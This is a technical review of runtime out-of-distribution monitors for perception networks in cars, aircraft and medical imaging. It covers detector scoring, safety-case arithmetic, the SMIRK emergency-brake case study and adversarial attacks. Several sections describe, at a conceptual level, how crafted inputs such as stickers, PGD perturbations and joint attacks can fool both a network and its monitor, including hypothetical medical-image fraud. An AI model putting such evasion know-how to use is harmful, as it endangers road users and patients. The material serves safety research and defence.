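# Adversarial robustness of runtime out-of-distribution monitors in safety-critical perception

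## Perception networks, novelty detectors and crafted inputs

Cars, aircraft and medical devices use neural networks to interpret camera images, laser scans or X-rays. A runtime out-of-distribution monitor is a safety component that checks, while the system runs, whether each input resembles the data on which developers trained the network. An input that does not is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the monitor should raise an alarm. The alarm can trigger a fallback, such as braking the car, handing control to a human or ignoring the input. Developers test how often the monitor detects OOD inputs and cite the result in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Adversarial robustness is the monitor's ability to keep working when someone alters the input to defeat it.

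### What a perception network outputs

The simplest perception network is a classifier, which assigns an image to one class on a fixed list. Driving and landing systems more often need an object detector, which outputs boxes on the image, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards boxes with low confidence. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find the runway in images of a landing approach and set this cutoff at 0.695. They counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes shared at least 70% of the total area they covered.

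An object detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, or get an object's class or size wrong. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that nobody can observe these errors directly during operation, because the correct answer is available only in testing. A monitor therefore has to infer them from indirect signs.

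Low confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is out of distribution. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class, then uses the softmax function, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), to convert the scores into values that resemble probabilities. Raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the leading class a confidence of about 98%. So do raw scores of −4, −8 and −9, because only the gaps between scores matter. An image that matches every class badly can therefore receive a near-certain label. The classifier also has no output for "none of these", because developers train most networks on the assumption that every input belongs to one of the known categories, which *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) calls a closed-world assumption.

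Cheng and colleagues gave a classifier for handwritten digits 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it labelled about 4,000 of them as a digit with a confidence between 0.95 and 1. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) attributes such errors to extrapolation, in which the network applies patterns it learned in training to inputs they do not fit.

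### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

An OOD detector computes a novelty score s(x) for each input x and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The sign convention varies between papers. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), for example, gives familiar inputs high scores and raises an alarm when the score drops below τ.

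Suppose an engineer tests a detector on ten acceptable images and five that should raise an alarm. The acceptable ones score 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.20, 0.29, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.62. The other five score 0.28, 0.44, 0.57, 0.71 and 0.90. The two groups overlap, so every threshold has a price:

| Threshold τ | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.30 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
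| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.65 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 5 |

The miss rate is the share of inputs that should raise an alarm but don't, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that do. Moving the threshold τ to lower one rate raises the other, so lowering both requires a better score function. To compare score functions without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input that should raise an alarm scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. In the example, this happens in 42 of 50 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

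Another common practice is to set τ so that 95% of valid inputs pass and to report the share of invalid inputs that the detector then catches. At that threshold, a detector checking ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car cannot brake that often, so a deployed system needs either a far lower false-alarm rate, with more misses, or a rule that waits for several alarms in a row. Each extra frame of waiting delays braking by a tenth of a second.

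### How detectors compute the score

Confidence-based detectors use the network's own output. The baseline version raises an alarm when the highest softmax value is too low, or equivalently when s(x) = 1 − max p_i is too high. Later versions try to correct the network's overconfidence. ODIN divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax step, and the energy score uses the raw scores directly. Cheng and colleagues divided the raw scores by 3 in their digit classifier and rejected every input with a confidence below 0.6, which filtered out a large share of the clothing pictures while keeping the digits.

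Distance-based detectors measure how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training data, for example from the nearest training examples. Features are the internal numbers that the network computes from an image before classifying it. A popular measure is the Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), where z is the feature vector, μ the training mean and Σ the covariance matrix. Because it accounts for correlations between features, it can flag an input whose feature values are each unremarkable but never occur together in training.

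Reconstruction-based detectors use an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Developers train the autoencoder on the same kind of data as the perception network, so it should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the novelty score.

Activation-pattern monitors record which neurons in a chosen layer switch on for the training data. At runtime they count how many neurons differ from the closest recorded pattern and raise an alarm when the count exceeds a limit. The related box monitor stores the lowest and highest values each neuron reached in training, adds a small margin, and flags any input that pushes a neuron outside its range.

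None of these families is clearly the best. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes conflicting experimental results and cites an earlier comparison in which several methods did much worse than their original papers had reported.

### Where a monitor can sit

Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by how engineers build them into the system. An internal monitor is part of the perception network, which developers train to output both a prediction and a measure of trust in that prediction. Some internal monitors include an option to reject the input. Others use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random neurons switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The drawback of a reject option is that changing the monitor requires retraining the whole network.

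An external monitor is a separate component, and a separate team can build it. It can read four kinds of signal:

- **The input.** A monitor at this point works without reference to the network and is good at spotting sensor defects and unusual lighting. For the same reason it cannot tell which images this particular network handles badly.
- **The hidden layers.** The activations carry rich information about how the network processes an image, but researchers have no agreed way to choose the layer, and the computation can be heavy.
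- **The output.** These monitors are cheap, though those that rely on confidence inherit its faults. Others check consistency, for instance whether an object flickers in and out of existence between video frames.
- **Another sensor.** A laser scanner or a second camera can confirm that something stands where the network reports it. It cannot confirm what a traffic sign means.

Most of the literature uses "OOD detector" both for components that examine only the input and for those that examine the network's hidden layers. Dario and colleagues would reserve "OOD monitor" for the first kind and call the second "out-of-model-scope monitors", because an alarm from the hidden layers could mean either that the input is unusual or that the network has processed an ordinary input in an unusual way. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous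 Systems*, draw a different distinction, between "filters" that form part of the model and "wrappers" that surround it.

In the runway study, Dario and colleagues placed three monitors at different positions, one after another. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. The second computed each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flagged extreme values. The third was a box monitor on the detector's final layer. The detector made an error on about 20% of 2,212 test images of runways that were absent from the training data. Together, the monitors missed 52% of those errors and rejected 39% of the images that the detector had processed correctly. They caught partly different errors, which supports combining them, but the researchers judged the loss of availability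 too great for a safety-critical system.

The researchers then degraded the images artificially. In the heaviest fog, the monitor of image statistics missed only 4% of the detector's errors, but it also rejected 94% of the images that the detector still read correctly. Under the heaviest random noise, it missed no errors, while the box monitor missed 94%, probably because the box monitor uses values from inside the detector, which the noise had also distorted.

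### Natural shift and crafted inputs

Fog and noise are examples of natural shift, in which unintended changes in the world or the equipment make the inputs differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the same things look different because of night, rain, a blurred lens, or a worn camera mount that vibrates. In a semantic shift, the content is new. Dario and colleagues use the term for both new classes of object and new attributes of known classes. Ferreira and colleagues apply it only to known classes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes seen by a detector trained on summer images. They call an object of an unknown class a novelty, and their example is a dog that crosses the road in front of a car whose network has no class for dogs.

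Unfamiliar inputs can lie inside or outside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside its ODD, while a rare European sign falls inside it. The car should cope with the rare sign, but the network may never have learned it because it appears in only a few training images.

A crafted input is one that someone has altered or built to cause an error. The alteration can be digital, with pixel changes too slight for a human to notice, or physical. Researchers have misled sign classifiers with black and white stickers on real road signs, and face recognition with printed glasses frames. Crafted inputs differ from natural shift because an attacker searches for them. Fog is as likely to produce an easy image as a hard one, but an attacker can try thousands of variations and keep the one that works. A miss rate from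 tests on fog therefore estimates how often misses happen by chance and puts no bound on what a deliberate search can find.

It is unclear whether crafted inputs count as OOD. Dario and colleagues class them among in-distribution errors, since the attacker usually starts from an ordinary image and changes it imperceptibly. Schotschneider and colleagues list OOD detection among the ways to detect attacks. Both can be right, because an attack on the network alone may disturb the features enough to raise the novelty score, but an attacker who knows about the monitor can also optimize for a low score. The second kind is known as an adaptive attack.

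### What the attacker knows and may change

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the architecture and training data. This category includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

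White-box access makes the search efficient. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's output or the novelty score, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method, follows this procedure and keeps the total change within the permitted limit after each step. Keeping the system secret offers only limited protection. Black-box attackers can estimate the gradient from the system's outputs, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries in recent work, or craft the input on a substitute network and transfer it to the target. NIST warns that researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks later broke, and it calls for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks.

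The perturbation budget is the amount by which an attacker may change an input, and any robustness figure depends on it. An attacker may add a change δ to an input x as long as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the limit. The common ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel, so with ε = 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, no pixel may shift by more than 8 levels. The ℓ2 norm limits the overall size of the change, and the ℓ0 norm limits the number of pixels that can change. These limits suit digital attacks. A sticker or patch can completely change the area it covers, so the natural limit is its size and position, and its pattern must also work at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting.

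Attacks on a monitored system have three possible aims:

- An **evasion attack** takes an input that should raise an alarm and lowers s(x + δ) until it no longer exceeds τ.
- A **false-alarm attack** takes a scene that the system could have handled and raises s(x + δ) above τ.
- A **joint attack** makes the network err while keeping s(x + δ) at or below τ.

NIST uses "evasion" more broadly, for any crafted input that changes a model's prediction, so an "evasion attack" in this sense may be designed without regard to the monitor.

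In the example with τ = 0.50, lowering the unfamiliar image's score of 0.57 by only 0.07 lets it pass, and raising the acceptable image's score of 0.46 by slightly more than 0.04 triggers an alarm. A detector that resists attacks in one direction may not resist them in the other. Stoica and colleagues found that ODIN and another detector, PRO, which both perturb the input to compute their scores, each defend against one direction but remain vulnerable to the other.

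Hardening the perception network can leave the monitor vulnerable. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional toy problem that has two familiar classes and two regions of unfamiliar data, where a perfectly robust classifier and detector are both possible. The example suggests that the usual adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label altered images correctly, is not enough for robust detection, and that training must include attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

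## The safety argument that rests on a runtime monitor

The argument in a safety case is a tree of claims. Engineers start with a broad claim, for example that an emergency brake meets its safety requirements on country roads, and split it into narrower claims until each is supported by a document that an assessor can check. Beside each claim they record its context and assumptions. Engineers in many industries draw these trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of graphical symbols.

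### How AMLAS builds a safety case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building the part of the argument tree that concerns a learned component. AMLAS takes the hazards and acceptable risk of the whole system as given, and mainly addresses networks trained on labelled data before deployment. Engineers have applied it in healthcare, cars and aerospace, according to the later journal version, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025).

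The method has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into terms they can measure. "Identify pedestrians" might become a rule that no predicted box may be more than 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.
3. **Data.** They collect separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification, and justify each as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
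4. **Learning.** They train the model and keep a log of their design choices.
5. **Verification.** People outside the development team test the model on data that the developers have not seen, or prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the system, test the whole in realistic scenarios and plan for the errors it will still make.

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a ready-made branch of the tree that engineers fill in with their own evidence.

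The runtime monitor belongs to the sixth stage. Hawkins and colleagues suggest statistical checks that inputs stay close to the training data. Under the deployment pattern, engineers must also show that the system has "sufficient monitoring" to identify any behaviour that could violate a safety requirement, and that its response to such behaviour is acceptable. The guidance sets no figure for what is sufficient, so engineers have to choose and justify one for each safety case.

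AMLAS mentions attacks only briefly. It names adversarial behaviour as one possible source of erroneous inputs, alongside sensor noise and a complex environment, and tells engineers to log such inputs. Its robustness requirements concern conditions like flooded roads and failing sensors. Hawkins and colleagues also doubt the practical value of some mathematical proofs of robustness, because an engineer who knows that a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 on one image still knows little about how it will perform in rain.

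### The monitor's part as a calculation

The contribution of a monitor to safety fits in one line. Take an encounter to be a situation that the system must perceive correctly, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the road. Then:

rate of harm = P(network error) × P(monitor silent | error) × P(harm | undetected error) + P(alarm) × P(harm | alarm)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(monitor silent | error) is the monitor's miss rate on the network's errors. This rate may differ from the monitor's miss rate on another set of inputs.

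The argument appeals to developers because it lets them estimate a very low injury rate without measuring it directly. Suppose that, with no attacker present, the network errs in 1 encounter in 1,000, the monitor misses 1 error in 100, and 1 undetected error in 10 injures someone. An undetected error then occurs in 1 encounter in 100,000, and an injury in 1 in 1,000,000. Without the monitor, the network's errors would cause an injury in 1 encounter in 10,000. Confirming a rate of one in a million directly would take millions of test encounters, but developers can get the same figure by multiplying the results of a few tests of ordinary size.

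*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures that correspond to parts of this calculation. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation the system loses to alarms. If every network error counts as equally hazardous, the residual hazard equals P(network error) × P(monitor silent | error), and dividing it by the error rate gives the miss rate. In the illustrative case, the residual hazard is 0.00001.

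Measured values can be far worse. Guerin and colleagues measured residual hazards of 0.14 and 0.25 for two simple monitors on a small image classifier. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a driving monitor in a safety case for a car that must react to a stopped car ahead.

Developers have to estimate the miss rate in advance, because monitors seldom provide an estimate during operation. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that runtime monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint, but not the probability of failure. They also usually cannot account for how often the system encounters each context, such as rain or darkness.

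### The four premises

The calculation supports a safety case only if four premises hold:

1. Dangerous inputs look unfamiliar.
2. Tested miss rates hold in operation.
3. The monitor and the network fail independently.
4. An alarm leads to a safe state.

**The argument assumes that dangerous inputs look unfamiliar.** An OOD monitor measures how unfamiliar an input is, but the calculation depends on the share of errors it catches. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of the errors on unfamiliar inputs and 95% of the errors on familiar ones, which rarely trigger it. If every error occurs on an unfamiliar input, its miss rate is 1%. If one error in ten occurs on a familiar input, the miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 10%, and the monitor reduces undetected errors by a factor of about 10 instead of 100.

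Guerin and colleagues used their image classifier and its two monitors to demonstrate that detecting novel inputs is different from detecting errors. They altered the brightness of the test images, then scored each monitor on how well it found the altered images and the classifier's mistakes. The autoencoder-based monitor was much better than the other at finding altered images. Yet their figures imply that it missed 43% of the classifier's mistakes and rejected 45% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A monitor that rejected 45% of images at random would have missed 55% of the mistakes.

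Hodge and colleagues observe that some researchers nevertheless treat "in distribution" as a synonym for "safe". They note that "out of distribution" does not mean "unsafe" either, since an autonomous system can handle an unknown situation safely. The safety case offers no guarantee in such situations, because engineers built it for the intended conditions.

The safety argument assumes that the monitor's miss rate in testing will hold in operation. But that rate is an average that depends on the mix of errors in the test. A monitor might miss half of the network's errors at night and 1 in 200 by day. If night scenes account for 1% of the errors in the test, the measured miss rate is about 1%. If they account for 30% of the errors on the road, the miss rate there is about 15%, although neither the monitor nor the network has changed. Guerin and colleagues warn that their measures apply only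 to one network in one operational design domain, and only if the test data represent that domain.

**The argument assumes that the monitor and the network fail independently.** Developers often measure the network's error rate on ordinary data and the monitor's miss rate on a separate collection of unfamiliar images. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor performs as well on the inputs the network gets wrong as on the whole collection. This condition can fail when the same problem affects both systems. For example, a smear on the camera lens might hide a pedestrian from the network and also blur the details that would have raised the novelty score. In the extreme case, the monitor misses every error the network makes. P(monitor silent | error) is then 1, and undetected errors occur in 1 encounter in 1,000, as often as they would without a monitor.

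**An alarm leads to a safe state.** This premise is about the last term of the calculation. If the monitor raises an alarm in 1 encounter in 100, and 1 alarm in 10,000 causes an injury, alarms lead to an injury in 1 encounter in 1,000,000. That equals the illustrative rate from undetected errors, so it doubles the total.

Guerin and colleagues tested the effect of a monitor's alarms in CARLA, a driving simulator. In 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare, sensor faults or other disturbances degraded the camera image. The monitor checked the image contrast and looked for detection boxes that appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. Scored frame by frame, it missed about a quarter of the detector's errors and reduced availability only slightly. However, about 15% of the runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor, and it prevented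 only half of those collisions while reducing availability by 80%.

Unlike stopping, some fallbacks do not even seem safe in themselves. In another experiment by the same researchers, a network chose emergency landing zones for a drone, and a monitor rejected zones that looked dangerous. If no zone remained, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. Rejecting a good zone could therefore make the landing more dangerous, and a score that counted only missed hazards did not measure this added danger.

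Crafted inputs undermine the calculation differently from an unlucky test, because they add undetected errors at a rate that depends on how often people attack and how often they succeed. Suppose someone presents a joint attack in 1 encounter in 10,000 and it works half the time. This adds an undetected error in 1 encounter in 20,000, five times the natural rate in the illustration. Neither the network's natural error rate nor the monitor's tested miss rate affects this figure.

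### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a published safety case

SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system from Sweden, is one of the few systems with a learned component that have a complete published safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues say they believe this safety case is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not invent the method. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) still uses SMIRK to illustrate how a safety case can incorporate an OOD monitor.

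SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They chose a very simple ODD: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. A human drives the car, and SMIRK intervenes only to brake.

The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, but the driver could still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The top safety requirement is therefore that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers assigned the "if" to the pedestrian detector and the "only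 if" to a monitor that rejects objects unlike the training data.

The system works in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, the process continues. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in that time.
2. YOLOv5, a widely available object detector, searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. It reports one if its confidence reaches 0.448.
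3. An autoencoder checks the part of the image inside the detector's box. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the object as an anomaly.
4. A set of rules checks the result against common sense, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

An alarm in SMIRK thus prevents automatic braking and leaves the driver to respond, whereas an alarm in the CARLA experiment stopped the car. The monitor runs only after YOLOv5 has reported a pedestrian, so it can remove detections, whether false or correct, but cannot add a pedestrian that YOLOv5 missed.

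This monitor guards against false pedestrian detections by the network. If it misses one, the car brakes for no reason, which is known as ghost braking. But if it raises an alarm over a real pedestrian, it can cause a collision by preventing the car from braking. The safety case treats the fallback as acceptable because the driver remains in control. It gives no probability that a driver who has not yet reacted will brake in time, so nobody can use it to calculate whether the monitor reduces total harm.

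### How the monitor makes its decision

The autoencoder compresses each image by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers. The novelty score is the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. The developers chose a threshold of 0.004 so that the number of rejected validation images roughly matched the number of true outliers among them.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. That worked well for large changes such as nightfall or fog, but a strange object on the road barely altered the score because the background filled most of the picture. They then tried several ways of cropping the image around the detected object. Stretching the contents of the detector's box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. The monitor therefore depends on the detector it is meant to check, since a badly placed box gives the autoencoder the wrong pixels.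 The developers also trained both networks on data from the same simulated figures. The design offers little reason to assume that the two networks fail independently, though neither choice proves that they fail together.

The autoencoder could not distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range. The developers blame a shortage of close-up training images, and they switched the check off for objects within 10 metres.

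The developers also adopted the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", which means that after the monitor has rejected an object, no later image can reverse the decision. They justify this by the ODD, which allows only one object at a time. The rule prevents an anomalous object from being accepted in a later image, but it makes a wrong rejection much more serious. A single wrong rejection stops SMIRK from braking for that pedestrian at all. Without the rule, it would delay braking by a tenth of a second, or about 2 metres at 70 km/h, because SMIRK processes ten images a second.

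### Verification results

The simulator had eight human figures and five basic shapes. The developers trained the detector on three of the adults and a few images of a cylinder, which served as an example of something to ignore. They used two more adults, a sphere and a cone for internal tests. A separate team carried out the final verification with a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. The only unfamiliar objects in all the tests were therefore four basic shapes.

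The verification team measured the detector alone and then with the autoencoder:

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, so the safety case depends on the monitor to meet it. The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. In most of the 23 false positives that remained within 80 metres, the detector had drawn a badly fitting box around a distant child. Borg and colleagues argue that braking would have been right in those cases.

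The monitor increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres roughly eighteenfold. The paper gives two counts for the misses with the monitor, 2,972 and 2,927. The lower one agrees with the other results, and both round to 3.2% of the 92,592 images. In the internal tests, the monitor had raised the miss rate only from 0.28% to 0.31%, so those tests did not reveal the larger increase.

Images of men accounted for 92% of the extra misses. Across all distances, the monitor raised the number of missed images from 54 to 2,600 for men, from 4,126 to 4,329 for children, and from 74 to 87 for women. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker, who did not appear in the training data. The most likely explanation is that his appearance produced a high reconstruction error. If so, the monitor worked as designed when it flagged an unfamiliar figure, but that figure was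 a person YOLOv5 had correctly detected. Road workers belong to SMIRK's ODD, and a country road is a plausible place to meet one.

Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections, or nine correct detections for each false positive. This ratio does not apply to real roads, because about 97% of the verification images showed a pedestrian, and a car on an empty road would have far fewer correct detections to lose. The benefit of the veto depends on how often the car meets pedestrians, how often it meets objects that resemble them, and how reliably the driver brakes.

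Another requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once. This allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test results use a limit of 3%. The detector alone had two or more misses in 0.13% of sequences, and adding the monitor raised this to 2.3%. The detector alone therefore meets both limits, while SMIRK with its monitor meets only the 3% limit.

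The team also tested the whole system in 38 simulated scenarios, then repeated them with small random changes. In the 25 original scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always began braking at the first opportunity and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, too close for it to stop. SMIRK never braked for the four shapes.

These scenarios could easily have missed the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of them, or eight runs counting the repeats. Across the verification images, the monitor rejected 3.8% of the correct detections of him. If it did so at the same rate on the first image of each scenario, all eight runs would pass about three times in four.

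The perfect record against the basic shapes is also weak evidence of how the monitor would handle real objects. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator contains only scripted objects, which leaves very little variety among those that SMIRK should ignore. They give an animal and a traffic cone as examples of objects that might cause ghost braking. An animal resembles a person more closely than a cube does, so a monitor that rejects every cube may still accept an animal. The developers also gave all the basic shapes the same simplified radar signature, and they concede that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the scenario tests.

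Borg and colleagues left attacks out of the safety case because they followed ISO 21448, the driving-safety standard known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), which covers foreseeable misuse but excludes attacks. They gave security a low priority for the same reason. Their log of erroneous behaviour covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's weakness at close range. It contains no crafted inputs, even though the monitor can veto braking and an attacker could therefore stop the car from braking by fooling the monitor alone. They see good reasons to consider safety and security together, and they proposed SMIRK as a starting point for future studies of adversarial attacks.

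## Whether dangerous inputs look unfamiliar, tested on medical imaging

The construction worker in SMIRK's tests was an unfamiliar input that the network handled well. The opposite case, a familiar-looking input that the network misreads, is more dangerous because there is nothing unusual for the monitor to detect. In medical imaging, this can happen when a patient has a disease that the network wasn't trained to recognize, or when someone deliberately alters the image.

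### Unfamiliar inputs and misread inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real task is to catch the network's errors, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for it. Some of them also devised the measures of safety gain and residual hazard. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

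D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. An ideal monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others, a task the researchers call out-of-model-scope detection. The set depends on the network, so retraining the network changes which inputs it gets right and therefore changes the ideal monitor. An ideal OOD detector depends only on the training data, so it would make the same decisions for a good network and a bad one.

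The researchers illustrate both mismatches with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their network classified 93.7% of the unaltered test images correctly. As they brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, but it still classified one cat correctly at the highest brightness. An OOD detector that flagged this washed-out picture would be working as intended, but the system would lose a correct answer. The network also misclassified a frog in an unaltered photograph. An OOD detector should accept that photograph because it comes from the same collection as the training data, so the error would reach the rest of the system.

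The brightened images also show how hard it is to say where unfamiliarity begins. After the mildest brightening, the network still gets four in five images right, and there is no agreed rule for whether such images are OOD. Whether the network's answer is correct is much clearer, and anyone with labelled test images can check it.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To measure the gap between the two tasks, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true answer to whether each image was familiar. They then counted how many of a network's errors it caught. They used three collections of familiar images and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained new classes of object, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had inputs crafted with standard attacks on the network. With two network designs, this made 54 combinations.

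The monitor did best on new classes, where the network is wrong about every unfamiliar image by definition, but it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most combinations. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were degraded or adversarially crafted. All the errors it missed were on familiar images.

The brightness figures show that such misses come from errors on unaltered images. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of unaltered images and images at the middle brightness step. The network misreads 6.3% of the unaltered images and 44.8% of the brightened ones. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened images and accepts all the others, so it misses 6.3 out of every 51.1 errors, or about 12%. It also rejects the 55.2% of brightened images that the network read correctly. If only one image in a hundred is brightened, the same detector misses 93% of all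 errors, because most of them occur on unaltered images.

OOD tests can also lead developers to choose the wrong monitor. When the researchers compared six real monitors, the rankings for OOD detection and error detection differed. A box monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage did not show in the OOD results. The researchers also found an easy way to improve a simplified version of it, by fitting it only to training images that the network had classified correctly. One of their networks had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these outliers stretched the boxes that define normal activity. Excluding misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in wrong rejections.

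### What novelty detectors do in medicine

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of image that a novelty detector in a diagnostic system should reject. The first is images unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a network for chest X-rays. The second is badly prepared images, including blurred ones, views from the wrong side and images from a changed acquisition protocol. The third is images of conditions missing from the training data.

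The researchers tested a range of detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and slides of lymph-node tissue. For one chest X-ray test, they trained a network on ten kinds of finding and held back four others: enlarged hearts, nodules, masses and collapsed lungs. They set each detector's threshold using a few sets of unfamiliar images and tested the detector on different sets, because a hospital cannot predict which unfamiliar images it will receive.

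Many of the detectors handled irrelevant and badly prepared images of the chest and retina adequately, but none did significantly better than chance on unseen diseases in chest X-rays. A likely reason is that a nodule changes only a small part of an image that otherwise looks like any other chest X-ray. SMIRK's autoencoder had the same weakness when it checked whole camera images.

These detectors caught the most obvious mistakes most easily. A radiologist would immediately notice a wrist X-ray in a chest clinic, even without a monitor. A disease that the network has never seen is a more serious hazard, and it produces an image that looks familiar.

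Recent work still treats detecting conditions left out of the training data and detecting images from a different dataset or type of scan as separate tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) labels the first kind of unfamiliar image "near" and the second "far". *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines filters that separate retinal photographs from other images before diagnosis. It acknowledges that this separation may be relatively easy, because hospitals take medical images with dedicated equipment under standard conditions. A high detection rate on such a task is weak evidence that a monitor would notice an unseen disease.

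### Who might alter a medical image

The people best placed to alter a medical image are often those who handle it legitimately. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, consider what could happen in the United States if insurers and regulators relied on neural networks to confirm diagnoses. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and they describe several hypothetical attackers:

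- A dermatologist who earns a fee for each operation could alter photographs of skin lesions so that the insurer's network confirms a need for surgery. The researchers mention a real dermatologist in Florida who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.
- A company testing a cancer drug could alter chest scans so that the tumours appear to the network to have shrunk.
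- An insurer that must pay for eye surgery after a positive result could alter images of mild cases to make the network report a negative one.
- An ophthalmologist could stick a patterned patch on the camera lens, which would make an outside company's network read every eye as diseased.

An attacker can make the fraud hard to prove by choosing borderline cases, on which specialists often disagree. Fixed camera positions and exposures also help the attacker, because the alteration, unlike one on a road sign, does not have to work in changing light or from different angles. Submitting another patient's image would be riskier. Retinas and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect the swap by comparing the image with the patient's earlier ones. A slight alteration leaves those identifying features in place.

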